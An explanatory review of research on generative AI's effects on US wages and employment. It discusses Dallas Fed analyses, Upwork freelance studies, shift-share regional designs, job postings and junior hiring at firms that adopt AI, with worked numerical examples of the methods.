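Average pay has risen quickly in computer systems design, one of the industries most affected by AI. *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Davis 2026), a Dallas Fed analysis, reports that employment in the industry fell 5% after autumn 2022, while average weekly pay rose 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. As in the information industry, the loss of lower-paid staff can explain only a small part of the rise. If everyone who left had earned half the industry's average, their departure would have raised the average by only 2.6%.

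These figures are compatible with those of Azar and colleagues, who remove pay growth common to a whole industry. Their estimate measures whether pay rose less in an industry's exposed jobs than in its other jobs, so a 17% raise for every job in computer systems design would not change it.

Davis compared 205 occupations and found that exposure did not predict wage growth after 2022. A relationship appeared when he accounted for the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers in an occupation out-earn beginners. This premium ranges from under 10% for fast-food cooks to over 100% for lawyers and credit analysts. The effect in the table is the change in annual wage growth associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

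| Experience premium of the occupation | Effect on annual wage growth |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 percentage points |
| Median (40%) | −0.05 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| 90th percentile | +0.2 points |

Davis's explanation is that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks but not knowledge from experience, so it competes with everyone in jobs where experience matters little. In jobs where experience matters a lot, AI replaces beginners and makes experienced workers more valuable. This fits Azar and colleagues' finding that starting pay fell most in junior positions, because an occupation's average can hide a loss for juniors and a gain for seniors.

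But Davis did not follow the pay of beginners and experienced workers separately over time. He also describes adding the combination of exposure and the premium to his regression, but does not mention adding the premium on its own. If he left it out, the result could partly reflect faster raises in occupations where pay rises steeply with experience, whatever their exposure to AI.

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) is the clearest example of the danger of relying on averages. Gan separates tasks that produce something, such as drafting a report (execution), from tasks that judge whether it is right, such as reviewing one (evaluation). He used a language model to score 19,265 tasks on this scale and compared white-collar occupations between 2019 and 2025. Occupations with a share of execution tasks one standard deviation higher had about 6% lower employment growth and about 0.9% higher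 mean pay growth.

Lower employment with a higher mean wage is consistent with a fall in labor supply, but if the missing 6% of workers would have earned 14% less than average, their absence alone would produce the higher mean. Gan warns that the OEWS averages cannot distinguish higher pay for the same worker from a change in who is employed, so he does not treat the employment result as proof of lower demand. Employment also grew more slowly in execution-heavy occupations in every period he examined from 2012 onward, with no break after 2022, and most of the difference is between broad groups such as office support and management.

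### Freelance platforms

Prices should change sooner on freelance platforms than in regular employment. Clients buy work by the job and can agree a new price each time, without being held to long contracts or company pay scales. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, written for Brookings by the researchers behind an early Upwork study, argues that regular employment adjusts more slowly, partly because each job combines many tasks and AI cannot do all of them.

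*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracks about 80,000 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, monthly jobs for freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading fell 2% relative to other freelancers, and their earnings fell 5.2%. Among those who still found work in a given month, jobs fell 4.7% and earnings 5.1%, so earnings per job hardly changed, although the earnings estimate is noisy. Freelancers with strong records lost at least as much work as the rest and did not cut their prices significantly. Even in this flexible market, the early adjustment was mostly in the amount of work rather than pay per job.

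Hui and colleagues could not separate demand from supply because they had no data on job posts, but Demirci and colleagues did. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) summarizes their results. Eight months after ChatGPT came out, clients were posting 21% fewer writing and coding jobs of the kind AI could automate, relative to jobs that depend more on manual work. Once image generators arrived, demand for image creation dropped 17% on the same measure. Clients decide whether to post a job before anyone applies, so a fall in posts is more direct evidence of lower demand than a fall in contracts.

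The decline has continued. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tracked 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to March 2026. In the most exposed fields, such as translation, the number of contracts per freelancer fell about 7% relative to unexposed fields, and about 10% over the last four quarters. Clients also gave less weight to education, experience and reputation, and shifted toward cheaper freelancers.

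The shift toward cheaper freelancers can lower the average price without anyone charging less. If clients split their contracts equally between freelancers who charge $50 an hour and others who charge $20, the average rate is $35. If the cheaper group's share rises to 60%, the average falls to $32. Siddiq and Zhang could not check whether individuals cut their rates because they saw each person's posted rate only once, in March 2026.

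Their sample includes only people who already had a contract in 2022, so new competitors could also have taken some of the work. Research described in the magazine Knowledge at Wharton suggests this happened in some fields. Many more freelancers, especially outside the United States, began bidding for software and data work, possibly because AI helped them overcome language barriers or a lack of training. In copywriting and translation, where demand shrank, freelancers were far more likely to move into new categories.

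Freelancers' moves between kinds of work help explain why prices changed so little in the early data. A writer who can start bidding for marketing jobs tomorrow has little reason to accept a much lower rate, so δ is high, and a fall in demand reduces the amount of work more than its price. For salaried employees, the same explanation requires a δ of about 20, which is much harder to believe.

Growing demand on Upwork also shows up mainly as more work rather than higher hourly pay. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares posts that ask for AI skills or tools with other posts in the same category and month. The AI-related hourly contracts involved 41% more hours but offered only about 1.5% more per hour, and fixed-price budgets were 52% higher. The study comes from OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from evidence that AI creates work. It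 also compares two kinds of project at the same time rather than tracking prices over time.

Chin and colleagues also compared how people use ChatGPT with what clients buy. Of 63 categories of work, 43 fitted a pattern of substitution, in which categories relatively common in ChatGPT use lost share on Upwork and relatively uncommon ones gained share. Posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall, while video and animation gained share. Of the 20 exceptions, 14 lost share despite relatively little ChatGPT use, so other forces were also changing demand.

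Hourly rates can stay the same while the price of finished work falls. If a freelancer who charges $30 an hour used to need four hours for an article and now needs two, the client pays $60 instead of $120. Similarly, a salaried writer might produce twice as many articles for the same salary. Wage data would show no change in either case.

### Why the pay results differ from the payroll records

| Data | Pay measure | Pay in exposed jobs, relative to others | Work in exposed jobs, relative to others |
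|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | base salary | little difference | fewer young workers |
| Employer survey (Azar and colleagues) | median hourly pay | down 4.9% | no detectable change |
| Online profiles (Azar and colleagues) | predicted starting pay | down 10.8% | fewer moves between employers |
| Computer systems design (Davis) | average weekly pay | up | down |
| Upwork (Siddiq and Zhang) | posted hourly rate | seen only once | fewer contracts |

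The employment results conflict less than they appear to, because the OEWS does not report age and is too imprecise to detect a decline mostly among the youngest workers.

Some of the disagreement about pay may come from the choice of comparison. The ADP pay figures compare exposed and less exposed jobs across the whole economy, while Azar and colleagues compare jobs within the same firm or industry. Suppose a software company raises pay by 4% for its exposed programmers and 6% for everyone else, while a warehouse company gives everyone 3%. The programmers did about as well as most other workers across the two companies, but worse than their own colleagues. Azar and colleagues also leave out retail, hospitality and most other sectors with few office workers.

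The sources also define pay differently. OEWS wages include commissions and tips, which ADP's base salary leaves out, so a loss of commissions would lower pay in the survey but not in the payroll records. In the Revelio data, starting pay fell most among people over 40 in junior positions, while the ADP study groups people by age, which puts these workers together with senior colleagues whose pay held up.

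None of this fully explains why ADP and Revelio differ on starting pay. Both cover new hires through June 2026, but ADP shows no clear relationship between exposure and starting pay for young workers, while Revelio shows a 7.5% fall for junior positions. The ADP result deserves more weight because ADP records actual salaries, while Revelio predicts them. A better test would apply the within-firm comparison to ADP's starting salaries in the same six sectors. Until someone runs that test, the OEWS is the best evidence that pay in exposed jobs has fallen, by 1% to 7% depending on the weights.

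## Shift-share designs: comparing places and firms with different exposure

Studies based on payroll files and wage surveys compare one kind of job with another, so the gap between them can widen just because people move from one kind to the other. Comparing whole cities avoids this problem, because a move between jobs in the same city leaves the city's employment unchanged. It also picks up any extra hiring by local companies that grow because of AI. Economists measure how strongly AI should affect each city with a shift-share design, which weights economy-wide changes by the city's earlier mix of jobs.

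### Building the measure

The formula is

z_r = Σ_j s_rj g_j

Here r is a place and j is an occupation. The share s_rj is the fraction of the place's jobs in occupation j at the start. The shift g_j is a change that is the same everywhere, such as the percentage by which AI changes national demand for occupation j. Multiplying each share by its shift and adding the results gives z_r, the change in labor demand expected from the place's mix of jobs.

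Suppose AI cuts demand for customer service agents by 10% and for programmers by 20%, and does not affect demand for nurses.

| | Change in demand (g) | Share of jobs in City A | Share of jobs in City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service agents | −10% | 20% | 10% |
| Programmers | −20% | 15% | 5% |
| Nurses | 0% | 65% | 85% |
| Expected change in demand (z) | | −5% | −2% |

For City A the sum is 0.20 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−20) = −5, and for City B it is −2, so demand should fall by 3 points more in City A. The shares must be measured before the change, because later shares would already reflect the jobs that AI had removed.

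Researchers don't observe the fall in demand for each occupation directly, so they substitute something they can measure, such as the number of robots an industry has installed, the percentage of its firms that use AI, or an exposure score. z is then an index of exposure rather than a percentage change in demand. In many studies j stands for industries, and r can be a firm.

### Reading pay and employment together

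If the two cities differ only in z, the two-curve model gives the effect of the 3-point gap. With β = 1 and δ = 0.5, pay in City A falls by 3/1.5, or 2%, relative to City B, and employment falls by half as much, 1%. Dividing the change in employment by the change in pay gives 0.5, which is δ. The result does not depend on the size of the shock:

[δΔα / (β + δ)] ÷ [Δα / (β + δ)] = δ

A measure that shifts demand, and has no other connection with pay or employment, therefore lets economists estimate the elasticity of labor supply, which they need to calculate supply shifts. The measure, z, is often an index, but its units cancel in the division. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2018), in *Bartik Instruments*, estimate the inverse of this elasticity, 1/δ, which would be 2 in this example. They regress wage growth on employment growth and use z as an instrument, a variable that isolates the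 part of employment growth that comes from demand.

The next table shows how the estimate changes if City A also differs from City B in some other way. All changes are relative to City B.

| What else happens in City A | Pay | Employment | Employment ÷ pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2% | −1% | 0.5 |
| Supply falls 1.5% | −1% | −2% | 2 |
| Supply rises 1.5% | −3% | no change | 0 |
| Higher interest rates cut demand by another 3% | −4% | −2% | 0.5 |

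If stricter immigration rules reduced the supply of labor in City A, a researcher would overestimate δ fourfold. Higher interest rates are a harder problem for research on AI. They also shift demand, so the estimate of δ would be correct, but the researcher would attribute the whole fall in pay and employment to AI, which caused only half of it, and could not detect the mistake from the ratio.

Slow-moving pay also distorts the ratio. If pay in City A has not yet reacted to the 3% fall in demand, employment is down by the full 3% and the ratio has no finite value, because it divides by a pay change of zero.

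### Migration and effects that every place shares

The δ that this method estimates describes labor supply to a city, which can differ from labor supply to an occupation or an industry. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2018) gives the example of workers who change industries easily but rarely leave their region. Labor supply is then elastic for each industry but not for the region as a whole.

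When people do leave, they affect the places they move to. Suppose two cities are the same size, demand falls 3% in City A but not in City B, and 1% of workers then move from A to B. Without the move, pay would fall 2% and employment 1% in A, with no change in B. With the move, pay falls 1.3% in A and 0.7% in B, while employment falls 1.7% in A and rises 0.7% in B. The move shrinks the pay gap between the cities from 2% to 0.7% and widens the employment gap from 1% to 2.3%. Across the two cities together, pay falls 1% and employment 0.5% with or without the move, so applying the 2.3% gap to the whole country would greatly overstate the job losses.

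Comparing places misses effects that reach every place equally. In the example with three occupations, demand fell 5% in City A and 2% in City B. Suppose AI also makes many products cheaper, and the extra spending raises labor demand by 4% in both cities. Demand then falls 1% in City A and rises 2% in City B. The gap is still 3 points, but the average has gone from a fall of 3.5% to a rise of 0.5%. Economists call this the missing intercept, after the constant term in a regression, which absorbs whatever all the places have in common. A local estimate can therefore be accurate without showing whether AI has raised or lowered employment nationally.

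### Two ways to justify the comparison

Cities with different job mixes also differ in other ways, such as schools, housing costs and immigration. So researchers have to explain why z should be unrelated to everything else that changes pay and employment. They can base the argument on either the shares or the shifts.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues base it on the shares. They prove that using z is mathematically equivalent to using the shares themselves as instruments, with the shifts only deciding how much weight each share gets. With two occupations this is easy to see. The shares add up to one, so

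z_r = g_2 + (g_1 − g_2) s_r1

Both shifts are the same everywhere, so places differ only in s_r1, the share of jobs in occupation 1. The study is then a difference-in-differences comparison of places with high and low shares. It is valid if, without the shock, pay and employment would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Their levels can still differ. City A may always have paid more, as long as its pay was not going to grow faster or slower for some other reason.

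Researchers can check whether high-share places were already on a different path before the shock, and what else is correlated with a high share. With hundreds of industries, they need to know which shares to check. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend calculating Rotemberg weights, which measure how much each industry's share contributes to the estimate and so how much an error there would distort it. In a standard estimate of labor supply from US census data for 1980 to 2010, the top five industries had more than 40% of the weight, and oil and gas extraction had the most. The estimate therefore depended heavily on comparing places with larger and smaller shares of oil and gas jobs. Those shares were also correlated with immigration, which shifts labor supply.

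Borusyak and colleagues base the argument on the shifts. Suppose a government drew lots to decide which of several hundred industries would receive a subsidy. High-tech cities might differ from other cities in many ways, but their industries would be no more likely to win. This would make z unrelated to those differences, even though the shares were related to them. The shifts do not have to come from a lottery, but industries with large shifts must not be concentrated in places where pay or employment was changing for other reasons. The argument also requires many independent shifts. With only three industries, the subsidy could go by chance to the one based in the fastest-growing cities.

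Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, advise against relying on the shares when they are "generic", meaning that they measure a place's exposure to many kinds of shock at once. The share of jobs in each industry is generic because a town full of factories is exposed to robots, imports and changes in what consumers buy, and the shares cannot separate these. Past immigration from a particular country is a more suitable measure because it mainly predicts where new immigrants from that country will settle.

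### Counting the shocks

Whether there are enough shifts depends on how evenly the jobs are spread across them. The effective number of shocks is

1 / Σ_j s_j²

where s_j is the average share of occupation j across all the places. In the two-city example, the averages are 15% for customer service agents, 10% for programmers and 75% for nurses. The squares add up to 0.595, so the effective number is 1.7. There are three occupations, but nurses dominate so much that the comparison is based on fewer than two.

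Borusyak and colleagues applied the formula to Autor, Dorn and Hanson's well-known study of how Chinese imports affected US manufacturing jobs, which covered 722 local labor markets and 397 manufacturing industries over two periods. Most people worked in services, where there was no import shock. Counting services as one large industry with a shift of zero gives an effective number of industries of 3.5. Leaving services out raises it to 191.6, or to 58.4 if related industries, whose shocks may move together, are grouped. In simulations, the method still worked well with the equivalent of 20 industries of equal size.

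When z leaves out the unaffected jobs, places with a larger share of manufacturing jobs have a higher z for that reason alone. Researchers must therefore control for this share, so that they compare places with the same share of manufacturing jobs but different manufacturing industries.

How certain the results are also depends on the number of shocks. Two banking cities on opposite coasts have similar values of z, and a bad year for banks hurts both. Ordinary methods treat them as separate evidence, or allow only for links between neighboring places. In *Shift-Share Designs*, Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018) gave industries random, made-up shocks, built z from them, and tested whether it affected real labor market outcomes in US regions. The true effect was zero, so a test at the 5% level should have found an effect about 5% of the time. It found one in up to 55% of the trials.

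Adão and colleagues developed standard errors that allow for these links between places with similar job mixes, and the resulting confidence intervals can be much wider. Borusyak and colleagues get valid standard errors by converting the data into one observation per shock and running the regression on those, which gives exactly the same estimate. A study with 700 cities and 20 industries then has 20 observations, which is a fairer measure of how much evidence it contains. Researchers who rely on the shares can use ordinary standard errors, but they have to defend the stronger assumption that high-share places would otherwise have changed like the rest.

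### Why generative AI is a difficult case

ChatGPT became available across the United States on the same day, so no city had it earlier than another. Only the mix of jobs varies. If every exposed occupation gets the same shift, g, and every other occupation gets zero, the formula reduces to

z_r = g × (share of the place's jobs that are exposed)

In effect, the study compares white-collar places with other places before and after November 2022. But white-collar places also had more of the technology firms that hired heavily during the pandemic, more people working from home, and more employers that depend on cheap borrowing. Checking for earlier trends helps less than usual because several of these factors also changed around 2022, and a confounder that started in the same year as the shock would not show up as an earlier trend. The pandemic also distorted the data for the years just before.

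Exposure scores differ between occupations, but they do not provide hundreds of separate shifts because they are far from random. They are high for work that people do on a computer, and those occupations also have similar levels of education and opportunities for remote work. If 100 exposed occupations each have 1% of the exposed jobs and their own independent shock, the effective number of shocks is 100. If the occupations move together in five groups with 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the jobs, it is 4.4. A few very large occupations, such as customer service agents, would also reduce the effective number, and collecting data from more cities does not increase it.

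Researchers could control for each place's total share of exposed jobs, as they do for manufacturing. This removes anything that affects all office work equally, but it also removes most of the variation between places. In the two-city example, 35% of jobs in City A are exposed, compared with 15% in City B. If City B had City A's exposed share but kept its own split between agents and programmers, its predicted fall in demand would be 4.7%, compared with 5% in City A. The gap between the cities would shrink from 3 points to 0.3, which would be very hard to detect.

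Later AI releases may give researchers several shocks to study instead of one. Image generators and chatbots reached the market at different times, and coding tools may improve sharply in one year and customer service tools in another. Each advance would affect a different set of cities. Researchers would need to measure what AI could do in each occupation in each year, but the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* describe only early 2023.

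### Robots and early AI in US regions

Most regional studies of AI follow Acemoglu and Restrepo's (2020) study of industrial robots, which covers 1990 to 2007. They measured how many robots each industry used per thousand workers and combined this with each industry's share of local jobs to compare employment and wages across the United States. Their shares are close to those in the study of Chinese imports. Borusyak and colleagues point out that the two studies would contradict each other if both relied on the shares, since they would be using essentially the same instruments to measure the effects of different things. The studies are compatible if each relies on its own shifts, which is plausible for robots because industries adopted them at different rates over many years.

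Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this approach to study AI between 2010 and 2021 in 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that form local labor markets. The shift is the percentage of firms in each industry that used AI in 2021, according to a US government survey. AI here means machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. A booming industry might both buy AI and hire more people, which would hide any job losses. Huang therefore used an instrument built from each zone's mix of industries in 1990 and the rate of AI adoption in European industries.

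The share of the population with a job fell 1.25 percentage points more in zones at the 75th percentile of exposure than in zones at the 25th, and average pay fell 3% more. This is the pattern expected when demand falls. If about 60% of people had jobs, 1.25 points is about 2% of employment, and dividing that by the change in pay gives a supply elasticity of about 0.7. This is lower than the figures for occupations, partly because it leaves out migration, since people who move away are no longer counted among either the workers or the population.

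Huang checked that zones with high exposure had not already been losing jobs and pay between 1980 and 2010, and controlled for robots and imports. But a zone's industry mix also affects its exposure to shocks other than AI, and the European data cover only 27 industries. The effective number of shocks is at most 27, and probably well below that because the industries differ in size. The losses were largest in manufacturing and low-skill services and among middle-skill workers, much as with earlier automation. That could be because the survey's definition of AI includes technologies used in factories and warehouses, or because the measure still picks up other changes in those industries. Either way, we can learn little from the result about how language models affect office work.

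Bonfiglioli and co-authors also find larger job losses in commuting zones more exposed to AI. They measure exposure by the growth of 19 AI-related professions, nearly all of them computer and mathematical occupations. Huang points out that firms may not use AI in the same places where people build it. Neither regional study covers the period since ChatGPT's release.

To estimate a national effect, Huang built a model of many regions that trade with each other and chose its parameters to reproduce the local results. If AI cuts the cost of the work it takes over by 27%, national employment and pay rise as more firms adopt it, even though the most exposed zones do worse than the others. If the savings are small, employment and pay fall, as theory predicts for "so-so" automation. Depending on the savings, one more AI-using firm in every thousand changes the employment rate by between −0.20 and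 +0.15 percentage points and pay by between −0.8% and +1.0%. These effects are implausibly large, and the model also implies that the same increase in adoption raises output by at least 2.3%. The model is more useful for showing how local losses can accompany national gains than for forecasting.

### Firms that hire from different universities

Comparing firms can avoid the problem of a single shock, if some have reasons to adopt AI earlier than others. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) compared firms by where they recruit, since firms tend to return to the same universities. State Street, a Boston financial company, hires mostly in New England, while its competitor BNY Mellon hires mostly in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. When a university starts producing more AI specialists, the firms that usually recruit there can adopt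 AI more cheaply.

The share in the formula is the fraction of a firm's staff who came from each university in 2005 to 2009, and the shift is the percentage of that university's graduates who work on AI at other firms. Suppose 4% of one university's graduates go into AI and 1% of another's. A firm that drew 60% of its staff from the first and 40% from the second gets a predicted AI share of 2.8%, while a firm with the reverse proportions gets 2.2%. The method uses a rise in the supply of AI specialists to estimate how demand for other workers changes.

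Hampole and colleagues used data from Revelio on about 58 million online profiles and 14 million job advertisements, covering publicly traded US firms from 2014 to 2023. They used a language model to extract about a million descriptions of AI projects from employees' profiles, then matched them to descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. An occupation's exposure to AI therefore differs between firms. For example, JPMorgan Chase used AI to assess credit risk, which affects accountants and financial specialists, while Walmart used it for pricing and supply chains, which affects buyers.

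Within the same occupation at the same firm, skills linked to a task became about 2% less common in job advertisements over five years for each standard deviation of AI exposure. An occupation's share of its firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years when the average exposure of its tasks was one standard deviation higher, and rose by about 7.5% when exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks. The rise supports the idea that people can move their time to tasks AI doesn't affect. In the February 2025 version, Hampole and colleagues used links between firms that hire from each other instead of links to universities, and the estimates were nearly the same, at 14% and 8%.

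Firms that adopted AI also grew. One standard deviation more AI adoption raised a firm's employment growth over five years by 6.8 percentage points. Highly exposed jobs tended to be in these growing firms, and that growth offset most of the loss in those jobs. Within firms, employment in well-paid, exposed occupations fell about 3% relative to the lowest-paid ones, but after including firm growth, the well-paid occupations gained slightly. Business and financial occupations lost 2.2% over five years. Food preparation lost 4.6%, even though AI does few of its tasks. Restaurants rarely adopted AI, so they grew more slowly than firms that did.

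Firms with links to Stanford or MIT may grow faster for reasons other than AI. When the researchers removed the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 firms that employed the most, and all high-tech industries, the effects became only slightly smaller. They also controlled for the overall supply of computer science and engineering graduates, since a firm that can easily hire AI specialists can probably hire other technical staff easily too.

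The conclusion that AI had modest overall effects applies only to the mix of jobs. Because of the missing intercept, gains and losses across occupations add up to zero by construction, so the study cannot show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. AI-using firms may also have grown partly by taking customers from competitors, which moves jobs between firms without creating any. The main estimates leave out computer and mathematical occupations because many of these workers build or maintain the AI. This excludes programmers, who are at the center of the debate about generative AI. The data end in 2023 and cover almost entirely the prediction and classification software that firms used before ChatGPT.

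### Comparisons after ChatGPT

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) measured each firm's exposure as the share of its spending that went to online labor marketplaces such as Upwork in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The data came from Stevens's employer, Ramp, which processes card payments and bills for thousands of businesses. By the third quarter of 2025, the most exposed group of firms had reduced that share by about 15 percentage points more than the least exposed. For every dollar they cut, they spent about 3 cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with about 30 cents in the next most exposed group.

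There is only one shock here, so the result depends on assuming that, without AI, the heavily exposed firms would have behaved like the rest, and they probably would not have. Firms often hire freelancers for temporary projects, so a firm that spent an unusually large part of its budget on them in one quarter would probably have spent less on them three years later anyway. The most exposed firms' spending also already differed significantly from that of the others at the end of 2021. Some of the fall may be real substitution, but Stevens's method can't separate it from projects ending.

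Johnston and Makridis compared industries within states, such as finance in Ohio, with different exposure to language models. According to Stevens's summary, the more exposed industries tended to gain jobs and pay, especially for younger and more educated workers, though the overall effects on pay were weaker. This points to higher labor demand, the opposite of Huang's finding for the years before ChatGPT. It also seems to conflict with the ADP payroll records, in which young people lost ground in exposed occupations.

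The studies may conflict partly because they count different groups of workers. An industry's workforce includes all its occupations. If a software company hires 20 fewer young programmers and 30 more young salespeople, employment of young workers in the industry rises while employment of young programmers falls. A comparison of occupations in the ADP records would show a loss, and the state-by-industry data would show a gain. Some of the growth may also come from sales of AI itself. Software companies are highly exposed to language models, but many also sell AI products, so they may have hired more people to meet customer demand even if AI reduced the number of workers they needed for a given amount of output. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know which firms in an industry adopted AI and whom they hired afterwards.

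## Job postings, AI-adopting firms and employers' own accounts

Payroll records and wage surveys reflect the choices of both employers and applicants. Job advertisements, like the posts on Upwork, come before anyone applies, so they show more directly what employers want. They can help explain why firms in the ADP payroll records hired fewer young people for exposed jobs at about the same pay.

### Vacancies and job seekers

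Suppose a company advertises ten programming jobs a month and takes two months to fill each one, so 20 jobs are open at any time. If it needs fewer programmers and advertises six a month, open jobs fall to 12. If programmers become scarce instead, it still advertises ten a month but takes three months to fill each one, and open jobs rise to 30. The company ends up with fewer programmers either way, but vacancies move in opposite directions.

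In the first year or two, when pay has often not yet reacted, vacancies are most useful for telling a labor shortage from a fall in demand. If a shortage lasts, pay rises, and some employers then give up on the position and stop advertising it.

Job postings also depend on how many people leave. If 20 of a firm's 100 employees leave each year, it posts 20 jobs to replace them. If only 14 leave, it posts 14, or 30% fewer, although it still wants 100 employees. Departures have fallen in the ADP records, so a fall in postings probably overstates the fall in the number of workers employers want.

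Market tightness is the number of vacancies per unemployed job seeker. It falls when labor demand falls and rises when labor supply falls. It also falls when labor supply rises, for example because AI lets people with less expertise do a job, but in that case employers have no reason to advertise fewer jobs.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, Ahn and Carollo (2026) calculated tightness for US jobs with high and low AI exposure. Official figures give vacancies by industry but not by occupation, so they divided each industry's vacancies among occupations in proportion to its online advertisements. If an industry has 100,000 vacancies and 30% of its advertisements are for programmers, programmers get 30,000. They divided the unemployed according to the occupations in which people had recently found work. When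 hiring into an occupation falls, this method assigns it fewer job seekers and makes its job market look tighter than it is. However, counting the unemployed directly from the household survey gave nearly the same results.

Since 2023, jobs highly exposed to AI have had fewer vacancies per job seeker than before the pandemic, especially where employers also ask for AI skills. In less exposed jobs, the ratio has returned to about its pre-pandemic level. A shortage of workers would have raised the ratio in exposed jobs, so a shortage is a less likely reason for the information industry's falling employment and rising pay, which Dvorkin and Marks's method classified as a labor supply shock.

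Unemployment followed the same pattern. After ChatGPT's release, the unemployment rate rose 1.4 percentage points in occupations where AI can speed up at least three-quarters of the tasks, such as software development and data entry, compared with 0.4 points in the two least exposed groups. Most of the increase came from unemployed people finding work more slowly, and job losses rose only a little. The most exposed group is 4% of the labor force, so the effect on national unemployment is small.

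Pay growth in exposed jobs also weakened. Ahn and Carollo compared the same person's hourly pay a year apart, which limits the influence of changes in who works in an occupation. Before 2023, pay grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation of exposure, but this advantage has since halved to about 0.4. Slower job finding and slower pay growth in the same occupations are consistent with a fall in demand.

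Hiring in exposed jobs recovered somewhat in the first half of 2026. Ahn and Carollo suggest that employers had become less uncertain about the economy and about what AI can do. If so, part of the earlier fall was postponed hiring, which uncertainty about AI may have caused even if AI was not doing any of the work.

### Job advertisements in Texas

*Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a September 2026 analysis by Dodini and Smith for the Dallas Fed, used millions of online job advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast. Dodini and Smith measured an occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that AI can automate, judging by how people use Claude. The share is nearly 5% for medical records technicians and highest in computer occupations. They compared occupations within the same industry, so an industry-wide slump in technology would not affect the results.

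For every 10-point difference in that share between two occupations, job advertisements for the more exposed one fell about 5% relative to the other by the end of 2023, and about 8% by early 2025. The same calculation for the whole United States gave similar results. A 10-point difference is large, twice the share for medical records technicians.

The study also addresses the concern that the ADP records miss young programmers who joined start-ups. If start-ups had taken over hiring, advertisements would have fallen less across all firms than at established ones. Dodini and Smith found no detectable difference between the two. At firms that advertised throughout the period, the fall reached 8% to 9% by early 2026. These firms also changed which jobs they advertised. If a firm's earlier advertisements were 10 points more automatable, the automatable share of its later ones fell by 2 points,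 nearly half the average.

Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced total online job advertisements in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. The true totals could be smaller or larger, because the estimates leave out any effect AI has on all jobs alike (the missing intercept) and rely on one company's usage data.

Job advertisements do not show who gets hired. Researchers at Örebro University and the research institute Ratio attribute most of the overall fall in Swedish job advertisements to a weak economy. But they also find that young people have had more trouble entering occupations where AI is common, while employment of older workers has risen.

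AI can also change how employers advertise and how people apply. Employers may post jobs they are in no hurry to fill because a chatbot can write an advertisement in seconds, and this would hide a fall in demand. If applicants use AI to send hundreds of tailored applications, some employers may stop advertising and hire through contacts, which would look like a fall in demand. Others may take longer to sort through the applications, and the jobs that stay open would look like a shortage of workers. Some advertisements now mention AI only to tell applicants that software may screen them, and Ahn and Carollo acknowledge that their data may count these advertisements as demand for AI skills.

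### Students who change their studies

According to Dodini and Smith, Texas administrative records suggest that AI has hurt the employment and earnings of recent graduates and led some current students to change their studies. This change in studies is a labor supply shock caused by AI.

The two-curve model shows how this could mislead an economist. Let β = 1 and δ = 0.5, and suppose demand for junior programmers falls 20%. Pay falls 13% and employment 7%. If students respond by turning away from the occupation, so that 20% fewer people offer to do the work at each wage, pay returns to its original level and employment ends up 20% below its own. Someone who looked only at the later years would see pay rising and employment falling, the usual signs of a labor supply shock, even though AI set off both changes. Job postings could help, because they would have fallen before the students reacted.

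Most of this response has probably not reached the labor market yet. Meanwhile, unemployment among new graduates rose 1.6 points over three years to 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Studies of adoption compare firms that use AI with firms that do not, instead of relying on exposure scores alone. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to early 2025, using Revelio's online profiles. They searched nearly 200 million job advertisements for "integrator" jobs, which are dedicated to bringing generative AI into a firm's work, and counted any firm that had advertised at least one as an adopter. The 10,433 adopters made up only 3.7% of firms but, because they are large, account for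 16% of employment.

Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment grew faster at adopters, as it had since 2015. The gap in junior employment was about the same when Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which removes the effect of anything that changes a firm's whole staff equally, such as falling sales. Among juniors at adopting firms, employment in highly exposed jobs fell about 7% relative to less exposed jobs.

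Adopters also removed tasks that AI can do from their job postings for junior roles more than other firms did, though the estimate is only marginally significant. They did not remove these tasks from senior postings or give juniors more of the work that seniors used to do.

A shortage of junior workers could in principle have led firms to adopt AI. To check, Hosseini and Lichtinger counted job postings, which fell at adopting firms from early 2023. Firms that could not find enough juniors would probably have kept advertising. The check is indirect because the count includes both junior and senior jobs.

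Nearly all of the decline came from hiring. Relative to other firms, adopters hired four fewer juniors a quarter, while about one fewer junior left. Adopters are five times as large as other firms and hire roughly 15 juniors a quarter, so the drop in hiring is about 27%. Hosseini and Lichtinger report 80% because they divide by the average for all firms, about five junior hires a quarter.

Even 27% may be too high, because the comparison uses numbers of hires rather than percentages. If junior hiring had fallen 20% at every firm, an adopter would have hired three fewer juniors and a typical non-adopter 0.8 fewer. The difference of 2.2 would then count as an effect of AI. The 9% fall in employment does not have this problem, since it is measured in percentage terms.

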